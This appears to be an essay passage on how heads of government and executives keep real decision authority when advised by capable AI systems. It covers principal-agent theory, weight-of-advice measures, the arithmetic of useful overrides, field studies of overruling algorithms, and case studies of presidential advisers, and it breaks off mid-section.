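# How leaders can keep their own judgment when advised by capable AI

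## What it means for a leader to keep the final say

Heads of government, ministers, chief executives and company boards make most of their decisions on advice. Economists use the term "principal" for the person or body that has the right to decide and answers for the result. An adviser supplies information, options or recommendations but has no right to decide. Leaders rely on advisers because advisers usually know more about the matter, but this also means that a leader can keep the right to decide while losing control of the decision. AI systems now do a growing share of the advising. On some questions they are more capable than the leader and the leader's whole staff, and they cost very little to consult.

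Suppose a chief executive wants her manufacturing company to grow by buying another firm and gives the task to an AI adviser. Over a weekend it screens several hundred candidates, recommends a maker of electric motors, values it at €200 million and drafts the paper the board will vote on. The owner is asking €150 million and has another bidder, so the board has four days. The chief executive reads the paper, finds nothing wrong with it and sends it on. The directors find nothing wrong with it either and approve the purchase, though a person could have said no at every stage.

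### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority usually goes to whoever has the relevant information, and people with formal authority often lack it. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole add that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

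In their explanation, a principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but she holds back when the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. She need not be lazy or weak to do so. Some of the possible projects would be disastrous, and without information she cannot tell which, so choosing for herself is a gamble. The subordinate's proposal may not be the one she would have picked with full knowledge, but it is unlikely to be disastrous, so approving it is her best choice. The chief executive is in this position. If she sets the recommendation aside, she is left with several hundred companies she knows nothing about.

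The chief executive loses the difference between the project she gets and the one she would have chosen had she known more. With a human subordinate, this gap comes from private interests, such as wanting a project that helps the subordinate's career or takes less work. An AI adviser has no career, but its recommendation can still differ from what the company wants, for instance because the chief executive's instructions left out something she cares about.

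Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays where it was. Two of them, overload and urgency, closely fit the acquisition. An overloaded principal has too little time to inform herself on each matter, so she endorses many projects that she would have refused had she been better informed. Urgency has the same effect. They remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands. In their account, some loss of control is worth accepting because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects.

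Aghion and Tirole use "rubber-stamp" for any approval by a principal who lacks information. A narrower sense is more useful for judging leaders, in which rubber-stamping means approving without any check that could have led to rejection. Deference means following advice because of who gave it, and it can be justified. A chief executive who has compared the adviser's last twenty valuations with the prices those companies later fetched, and who would have dropped the adviser if the valuations had been far off, has a good reason to trust the twenty-first. The way to tell deference from rubber-stamping is to ask what in the procedure would have stopped the purchase if the adviser had recommended a bad company. If nothing would have, the approval was a rubber stamp, even if the executive spent an evening reading the recommendation.

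An override is a decision that departs from the adviser's recommendation, and it may be wise or foolish. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A board that turned down every acquisition would never over-rely on advice to buy, but it would also miss every good company. Counting overrides therefore shows very little about a leader's judgment, which depends on how often the leader is right when the adviser is wrong. Single outcomes are not much better evidence, because an acquired company can fail even if buying it was the best bet given what anyone could have known at the time.

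### Measuring the influence of advice

Researchers measure influence with a procedure called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant gives a first answer, sees advice, then gives a final answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AI systems, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, identified the features it highlighted to show that they had read it, and predicted again.

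Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It is the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the chief executive had written down her own valuation of the motor maker, €100 million, before she opened the adviser's paper. The adviser's figure is €200 million, and after reading the paper she settles on €160 million. She has moved €60 million of the €100 million between the two figures, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it in full.

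When the choice is whether to buy, advice can decide the outcome even if it has only a moderate influence on the leader's estimate. At the owner's asking price of €150 million, the deal looked bad by the leader's first estimate but looks good by her revised one. Any weight above 0.5 on the advice is enough to change her decision at that price, so a weight of 0.6 does so even though it sounds like shared control.

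*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after an AI recommendation. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.41. That average includes 77 people, nearly a fifth of the investors, who changed nothing. Those who did revise gave the advice a weight of 0.51 and also made some changes it had not recommended. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants took advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI and a human expert. The average weights for these sources differed by less than 0.06. None of the differences was statistically significant, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest one.

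People seem to rely more on an adviser they believe is accurate. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21, with an AI's recommendation to help. Those who thought the AI more accurate gave it more weight, by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points of believed accuracy. Those more confident in their own first judgment gave it less weight, at a similar rate. These are correlations, and participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy may differ from its actual accuracy.

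The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate: someone who starts at 100, sees 102 and ends at 105 has a weight of 2.5. In one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore leaves out gaps of under five units and limits every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. A weight also measures how far a person moved, but not whether moving was a good idea. And it requires a first estimate, which a chief executive doesn't have if she reads the adviser's paper before forming a view. She also never had a first view on which of several hundred companies to consider, so the measure misses the adviser's largest influence on the purchase.

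### How far leaders use AI advice in 2026

Surveys record how much leaders use AI, but not how far they follow it. The best figures on business come from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), for which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked the same questions of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. The average was about an hour and a half. In the American and British samples, chief executives used it more than finance chiefs and other senior managers did.

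Executives were using AI for about an hour and a half a week on average at the start of 2026, which is too little to suggest that AI systems were running many companies. But use was rising quickly. Among the British executives, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year and the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25%, so average use is probably higher now. Yotzov and colleagues did not ask what executives used AI for, so an hour spent polishing emails counts the same as an hour spent weighing an acquisition. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite another survey, by Ransbotham and colleagues, in which 76% of executives regarded agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks semi-independently) as more of a coworker than a tool.

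The evidence on heads of government is a handful of press reports, the fullest of which concerns South Korea. On October 21, 2026, President Lee Jae Myung posted answers from Gemini, Google's AI model, to defend having the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. According to Gemini's response, the claim that they should stay away contradicted the law that places both agencies under the president. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and published answers that supported the opposite view. One lawmaker accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had checked facts about the law and had not asked how to govern. The timing gives that reply some support. Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, so he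 seems to have used the October answers to defend his position rather than to form it.

A report about Donald Trump comes closer to advice on a decision. Goddard (2026), in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, quotes an account in Time magazine of a meeting in December 2025 at which Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told Time that Grok described Maduro as deeply unpopular and predicted that many would celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and there were celebrations. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Time's account leaves open the question in the title of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). Nobody recorded what Trump expected before he asked, so we can't tell how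 much Grok's answer changed his view. One correct forecast is also weak evidence that a forecaster is good. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 how he uses AI, he answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to Han (2026) in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

AI advice can also reach a leader who never uses a chatbot. In November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a conference speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that Burnham writes most of his speeches himself (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*). The stakes were low, but aides can use AI in the same way to prepare a briefing note or a list of options, and the leader may not know that there is AI advice to weigh.

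### What a usable veto needs

Nearly every leader has the formal power to reject a recommendation. To use it well, a leader needs some information that did not come from the adviser, enough competence to judge it, and the ability to bear the consequences of saying no. If any of these is missing, her authority is little more than formal.

Everything the chief executive knows about the motor maker comes from the adviser's paper. Rereading it may reveal a contradiction, but not a fact that the paper omits. Calling two of the motor maker's customers might, and so might talking to the engineer who has bought its motors for ten years. Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI ethics, points out that a chatbot's answer may not derive from the sources it lists, so somebody has to open them and check whether they agree with it, and an organisation has to set aside resources for that work. Bryson (2026), in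 *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, also describes trying several independent models, preferably from different countries, when an answer is not easy to get. Asking the same model a second question is a much weaker check. In the Korean dispute, both sides consulted Gemini, and each found support for the view it already held.

Independent facts are of little use to someone who cannot interpret them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at once and without effort or expense, from soft information, which is a bare suggestion. In practice, the difference depends largely on the reader. A cash-flow model is hard information to a finance director but close to a bare suggestion to a director who has never built one. People may also misjudge how well they can check what they are told. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and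 Capraro in which participants with an AI answer at hand largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, got them right less often and became much more confident.

How much a principal loses by saying no depends first on the fallback, meaning what happens instead. In Aghion and Tirole's model the fallback is harmless, because no project goes ahead and everyone knows the result is zero. The chief executive's fallback is worse. The rival bidder gets the motor maker, she has lost four days, and she has no second candidate ready because the adviser's search produced only one name. She would also have to explain to the board why she set aside an adviser that may well have a better record than hers.

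She could take her doubts to the directors before the vote, but that carries a risk too. In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive who asks the board for help reveals that she could not solve the problem alone, which makes the board more likely to replace her. Consulting an AI system is private and nearly free. The more capable the system, the less often she goes to the board, and the less the directors learn. The shareholders' best response is to choose a friendlier board, one less ready to dismiss her, which restores some of the flow of information but weakens monitoring. This result is theoretical and not based on data from actual boards. In the acquisition, it would mean that the directors receive a finished paper instead of being asked to help solve the problem, as they once would have been.

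## When overruling a better adviser improves the decision

A leader who has her own facts, understands them and can accept the fallback is able to say no to an AI adviser, but there is a strong argument that she shouldn't. When two parties disagree about a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. If the adviser is right more often than the leader, it is also right in most of their disagreements. A leader who overrides it whenever she disagrees will therefore make worse decisions than if she deferred to it, and those decisions will harm her staff and shareholders. On this argument, she should approve whatever the AI recommends.

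The argument holds for a leader who overrides her adviser every time she disagrees. She could instead override only when she has unusually good grounds, and simple arithmetic shows how good they need to be.

### The condition for a useful override

Suppose the adviser's recommendation is right with probability p. The principal overrides a share d of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. The final decision is therefore right when she leaves a right recommendation alone or overrides a wrong one:

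accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

If she never overrode anything, accuracy would be p. Overrides improve on that only if the errors she removes, (1 − p)d, outnumber the errors she adds, pf. Rearranged, the condition is:

d ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

The left side measures how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The right side is the odds that the adviser is right.

Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, and a chief executive overrides 40% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 recommendations, she corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones but spoils 9 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. This happens even though she is four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Her overrides would improve accuracy only if she were more than nine times as likely to do so.

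If the adviser is right 98% of the time, the required ratio rises to 49. A chief executive who still caught 40% of the errors would improve on the adviser's accuracy only if she rejected fewer than one in 120 of the good recommendations. With her old habits, she would lower accuracy from 98% to 89%.

The condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. In the first example, only 4 of 13 were. Someone who overrides at random has a ratio of 1, so their overrides improve decisions only if the adviser is wrong more than half the time. The calculation also leaves out slower effects, such as the skill people lose when they stop making judgments themselves.

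But p can vary between decisions. An adviser that is right 98% of the time overall may do no better than a coin toss on some recognisable kind of case, such as products that nobody has sold before. The condition applies to each kind of case separately, so a leader who knows where the adviser is weak can improve on its advice there without being the better judge overall.

### When one mistake costs far more than the other

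Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost much more than others. Suppose the adviser recommends going ahead with a project. If the project is good, refusing it costs the company G, the gain it misses. If the project is bad, approving it costs L. Overrides now pay if:

d ÷ f > [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [G ÷ L]

Buying the motor maker at the owner's price would gain about €50 million if the adviser's valuation is right, but a disastrous purchase would lose the whole €150 million. With an adviser that is right 98% of the time, these stakes lower the ratio required to overrule it from 49 to about 16, so a chief executive whose ratio is 4 should still approve the purchase.

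Now suppose the AI recommends putting a new motor into production without a final safety test. Skipping the test saves €10 million if the motor is sound and costs €150 million in recalls if it is not. The required ratio drops to about 3.3, so her ratio of 4 is high enough. Over a thousand proposals like this one, she would stop 8 of the 20 bad ones, saving €1.2 billion, and block 98 of the 980 good ones, giving up €980 million. The company would be €220 million better off, even though the share of correct decisions would fall from 98% to 89%.

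This is the best argument for a veto that a leader reserves for irreversible losses. If she can approve a postponed project next quarter, a mistaken refusal only delays it, while a mistaken approval may be permanent. The argument is weaker for the motor maker, because the rival bidder makes a refusal permanent too. It also doesn't justify extra caution for its own sake. If the adviser has information about the stakes, its recommendation should already account for them, so a leader who adds her own safety margin may be counting the same danger twice.

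Some expensive errors are easy to spot. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing software that put a $23 million price on a textbook, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000 each. Anyone who glanced at those prices would have stopped them, and would have run almost no risk of blocking a sensible one. A capable adviser's mistakes are more likely to look plausible, so these cases support a quick check for absurdities more than a general habit of overriding.

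### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Someone who knows this should disregard the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account. Even if the formula is right 90% of the time in general, it is nearly always wrong about people who have just broken a leg.

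Meehl himself favoured the formula in most cases. The example is persuasive because the fact is certain and settles the question. A chief executive's feeling that the motor maker's owner was evasive over dinner is much weaker evidence. It may mean something, but she has probably had the same feeling about owners whose companies turned out well, and she is unlikely to have kept count.

She can also tell the AI about the broken leg, which she couldn't do with the formula. Suppose a customer mentions that the motor maker is about to lose its largest contract. She can give the AI this fact and ask for a new valuation. If the recommendation changes, she no longer needs to override it. If it doesn't, either the contract mattered less than she thought or the AI mishandled the new fact, and the AI's reasons may help her tell which. Her strongest remaining grounds for overriding the AI are facts she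 has promised to keep secret or can't put into words.

### What happened when people overruled the score

The older field evidence comes from scoring and pricing tools much simpler than the AI systems of 2026. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and let managers hire whomever they liked. The firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed, because the median worker spent several weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. After the test came in, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

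Hoffman and colleagues looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a lower-scoring applicant while a higher-scoring one went unhired. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. In the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output either.

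If the managers had been spotting broken legs, the low scorers they chose should have stayed longer than the high scorers they passed over. Some of those passed over were hired at the same firm a month or more later, so their stays could be compared. Greens first passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows first passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens first passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could have been chance.

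The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so when a green applicant turned down a job, the manager could appear to have ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways. They caution that managers' private impressions may be more useful in complex jobs. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

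Evidence on judges shows how much individuals differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large American city where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain. Judges received cases more or less at random, so they could be compared. For each judge, the researchers estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same number of people as the judge did.

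On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin. The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

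Judges may also follow or reject a score for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), a second study of bail, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because it changed the consequences a judge could face for the decision. Leaders may also follow an adviser because they feel safer making a mistake it recommended than making one on their own.

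Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a seller of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Overrides probably helped with growing products because newer products have short sales histories, so a merchant who talks to mechanics may know things about them that are not yet in the data.

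The fashion retailer Zalando tried to predict which overrides would be bad. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they set the same discount in every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) first ran a trial covering 32,000 products, in which they blocked a random selection of the overrides that the company's software predicted would do badly. This raised profits. In a second trial, with about 650,000 products, they blocked overrides of every kind. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, because the overrides that the software predicted would do well had been raising profits. A company that records its overrides may therefore be able to keep the good ones and block the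 rest.

All these tools worked from a fixed set of inputs. An AI system that can read interview notes, customers' emails and the trade press misses less, so a manager's private knowledge is probably less of an advantage over it than it was over a green, yellow or red score.

### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

If people help mainly where the adviser is weak, an organisation could let the AI decide when it is confident and leave the other cases to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o was then a leading OpenAI model, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 80%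 of the statements rated at 80% were true.

Participants got 73.5% of the statements right and the AI alone would have got 73.3%, but they did well on different cases. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the others to people. This got 74.9% right, compared with 72.3% when people saw the AI's estimate and had the final say on everything. Showing people the estimate on the cases left to them made almost no difference.

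The participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but overrated what they had found out on their own. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' slight neglect of the AI would have added 0.1. In an earlier study, radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Leaders could resemble either group, so advising them to trust the AI more may not address their main error.

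In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the same designs would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. They assumed people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's.

| Predicted accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
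| Share of cases left to people in the split design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every case slightly improved on the older model alone, but with the newer model it lowers accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. An adviser that is right 86.4% of the time requires a ratio of about 6.4, and these participants would fall short of it. The split design still lets people decide about one case in seven, but it adds only a few tenths of a point because people barely beat the AI on most of those cases. The newer model is probably more accurate than the table suggests, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

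A chief executive may know her industry well, which could give her an advantage over these participants, who were members of the public with no special knowledge of the statements and spent about 45 seconds on each. But the split design needs thousands of past cases with known answers to establish that the AI is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A company can have that many for prices or customer credit, and the evidence favours letting the AI decide most of those cases. It has far fewer for its largest decisions, such as buying a motor maker, so on those she cannot precisely check the AI's confidence or her own record of overrides.

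Medicine is a harder test because the people involved are professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 22, 2026) presented results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the findings. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and web search, and 22% without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

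According to Park's report for the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), the technology site TechCrunch objected that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that they did not establish how patients would fare. A study with real patients is under way in Boston. Even so, it is hard to attribute a 33-point gap on emergency cases to the choice of physicians.

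These figures compare the AI with physicians working separately, so they don't show what would happen if physicians could overrule it. Someone who is usually worse than the adviser can still catch some of its errors. But a diagnosis has many possible answers, so a physician who correctly suspects that the AI is wrong improves the result only if she then finds the right disease. In the formula, d now covers only the wrong recommendations that she replaces with right ones. The same is true of a chief executive who rejects one acquisition and chooses another from a list of several hundred.

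### Disagreements about goals

So far, "right" has had an agreed meaning, but bail decisions also depend on what a judge values. A judge may overrule the algorithm because she predicts misconduct differently, or because she wants to release more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed to measure only the first kind of disagreement. Choosing how many people to release means weighing defendants' freedom against everyone else's safety. An algorithm can estimate how much misconduct would follow from each release rate, but even a perfect estimate would not determine which rate to choose.

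Disagreement can also be about how much risk to take, and in that case better information helps only up to a point. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a principal who has an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or hand the decision to a person who knows more but has somewhat different preferences. The same reasoning applies to a board considering whether to leave a decision to a better-informed AI.

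Suppose the board wants to buy a company only if the chance of success is above 60%, while the AI, whose instructions stress growth, would buy at anything above 40%. The current estimate is 50%. If the AI's research will move the estimate to either 20% or 80%, the board and the AI will agree either way, and the board gains by leaving the decision to the AI. If the research will move it only to 45% or 55%, the AI will buy in both cases and the board would refuse in both, so the board should keep the decision. In Xu's model, handing over the decision helps the board only when the extra information can move the estimate above both thresholds or below both.

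A better-informed adviser can leave the board worse off. If the estimate is 35%, an AI that does no research will refuse to buy, as the board would. Some research might move the estimate to 25% or 45%, and at 45% the AI will buy even though the board would not. The board can avoid this by asking for the estimate instead of the decision and applying its own threshold, provided the estimate is honest.

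In this example, the conflict would disappear if the AI could predict success with certainty, because both sides want to buy companies that succeed. Other conflicts would remain. Suppose the AI proves that buying the motor maker and closing its only factory would raise profits by €5 million a year. A director who votes against the plan because 600 people in a small town would lose their jobs has made no factual error, and a more accurate forecast would give her no reason to change her vote. The condition for a useful override does not apply to her, because p measures how often the adviser is right about profits, and she objects that profits are not all that matters.

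A leader's values alone do not justify overriding advice. A chief executive who rejects a good acquisition because it would strengthen a colleague she dislikes is pursuing a goal that nobody gave her. Xu shows that requiring a human decision-maker can make some decisions worse if that person's aims differ from those of the people the decision is meant to serve. The right to decide goals comes from a mandate, such as an election or the board's duties to the company, and an adviser's accuracy does not give it a mandate.

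Leaders often mix disagreements about forecasts with disagreements about values, and can be tempted to defend a doubtful forecast as a matter of principle. One way to separate the two is to ask the leader which forecast would change her mind. If the director would accept the plan once she was sure the 600 workers would quickly find other jobs, her disagreement with the AI is at least partly about the local labour market, where its forecast may well be more accurate than hers.

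## How human advisers come to shape leaders' decisions

A director who opposes closing the factory can defend her values without help, but she has to know something about local jobs to question the AI's forecast about them. Heads of government often face the same difficulty with higher stakes. Some take office knowing little about war. When they decide whether to wage one, heads of government take advice from generals, diplomats and intelligence officers who have spent their careers on the subject. Political scientists have studied how such advisers influence decisions, mostly in the United States, where archives hold detailed records of presidents' meetings.

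### Why the leader's own knowledge matters

In 2017 the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders asked why experienced advisers serve some presidents well and others badly. She treats the president as a principal and the advisers as agents whose preferences and biases may differ from the president's. She argues that the result depends on the president's knowledge of foreign policy rather than general management skill, because expertise transfers poorly from one field to another. Even chess masters, for example, struggle to make sense of a board with the pieces placed at random.

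Knowledge helps a president monitor advisers. A president who understands war plans can notice what a plan leaves out, and advisers who know that an informed person will read their work are more likely to criticise it themselves first. An inexperienced president lacks both benefits, and asking for more detail may not provide them, just as a patient who hears a full explanation of a treatment usually still can't judge the doctor's choice.

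A president's knowledge also affects how much power advisers think they have. Advisers who expect to get their way work harder, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, but they may doubt a leader's promise not to interfere. A president's ignorance makes that promise believable, because no briefing can pass on an adviser's twenty years of understanding. If the adviser's whole advantage were one fact, such as the number of enemy tanks, the president could learn it and take back the decision. Saunders accepts that a free hand can encourage advisers to gather information, but she expects it to make them overconfident too, and overconfident people tend to stop looking early because they think they already know enough. Advisers with a free hand may also investigate only the part of a problem that interests them.

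Saunders's last mechanism is that inexperienced presidents are more tempted to leave out respected advisers who are likely to dissent. Appointing such advisers is part of what the political scientist Alexander George recommended under the name "multiple advocacy", but it is riskier for a novice because a public disagreement with a famous adviser would confirm doubts about the president. Saunders also suggests that advisers give novices plans that sound more certain, although she notes that there is little evidence on whether novices dislike uncertainty more than experienced leaders do.

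### The same advisers under two presidents

The two American wars against Iraq are an unusual comparison because several of the same people advised both presidents. Dick Cheney was defence secretary in 1991 and vice-president in 2003. Colin Powell was the country's most senior military officer in the first war and secretary of state before the second. The presidents were father and son and belonged to the same party. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice-president, whereas George W. Bush had almost no experience of foreign policy.

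In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing on how to attack the Iraqi forces that had occupied Kuwait. Defense Secretary Cheney and General Powell first questioned the plan at length at the Pentagon. Cheney concluded that attacking with the troops then in place would be very risky, and he thought the president had to understand the risks step by step. The next day, Bush and his national security adviser also asked many questions and reached a similar conclusion. Powell, who had doubts about using force, later influenced when the war ended. The United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left its ruler, Saddam Hussein, in power.

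In March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, a Pentagon official briefed George W. Bush on plans for Iraq after the war. Bush said little, except that he wanted to see how they would deal with the Iraqi army and intelligence services. The next day the commander of the invasion told him that "lord mayors" would take charge in the main towns, which seemed to satisfy him. Another time he asked his national security adviser, "A humanitarian army is going to follow our army into Iraq, right?" Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, controlled the planning for the occupation and defined the task to suit the small force he favoured. Powell was sceptical about the war, but his main achievement was to get Bush to involve the United Nations.

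Saunders argues that the younger Bush's inexperience let his advisers badly underestimate the risks of invading Iraq with a small force, and that a proper estimate might have prevented the war. She does not claim that an experienced president would have wanted a different policy. Bush disliked nation-building before he took office and chose advisers who agreed. Cheney had supported the decision to leave Saddam in power in 1991. Powell's theory was that Cheney's views had changed little since then, but that the elder Bush, who was sure of himself on foreign policy, had kept them in check. The elder Bush thought Cheney had become much more hard-line, but he added that "it's not Cheney's fault, it's the president's fault".

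Saunders concludes that a team of veterans can't make up for a president's inexperience. Veterans bring overconfidence and agendas as well as knowledge, and somebody has to tell the knowledge from the rest. When veterans disagree, a president without independent knowledge has little basis for choosing between them except their seniority or confidence.

Two cases are too few to show that experience made the difference. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had changed how the younger Bush's officials saw the danger of doing nothing. His father's team could expel Iraq's army from Kuwait without a plan for governing Baghdad, but his own team had to govern Baghdad too, and failed. The presidents also differed in temperament. Many accounts describe the younger Bush as stubborn and resistant to new information, and he might have asked just as few questions after ten years as a diplomat. Much of the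 evidence comes from journalists and officials looking back on a war that had gone wrong, when it was easy to see which questions should have been asked.

Saunders also compares the younger Bush at different points in his presidency. By 2007 he was challenging his advisers, consulting outside experts and overruling powerful opponents of sending more troops to Iraq. That fits her argument, but the war was going badly by then, which would have led most presidents to ask more questions. Experience also has drawbacks. One study she cites suggests that the elder Bush's expertise may have intimidated people who fundamentally disagreed with him.

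### Evidence from 2,685 meetings

A much larger study, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024), uses the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, rather than a few famous decisions. It examines whether hawkish advisers, those more inclined to favour force, lead presidents to make more aggressive decisions.

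The researchers needed a measure of hawkishness that didn't depend on what people argued for in the meetings, and they couldn't survey officials from as far back as the Truman administration. Instead, they used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered 15 questions on matters such as containing communism by force. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how the answers varied with party, education, military service and other biographical details. They then collected the same details about the 1,134 people who spoke in the meetings and used the model to predict a hawkishness score between 0 and 1 for each person. They adjusted the scores of senior officials because the two parties had swapped positions on foreign policy early in the Cold War.

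The 2023 draft of *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* illustrates its hawkishness scores with a 1954 meeting. Admiral Arthur Radford, the top military adviser, has a score of 0.72, and President Eisenhower has 0.38. The scores are based on what people with similar backgrounds tended to believe, so they can be wrong about individuals. Vice President Richard Nixon has only 0.42, less than the treasury secretary, though other research places him among the more hawkish Cold War presidents. If such errors are roughly random, they probably make advisers' influence harder to detect.

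The meetings involved real deliberation. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked others for information or advice, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. An adviser with a higher hawkishness score than 80% of the speakers was 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than one with a higher score than only 20% of them.

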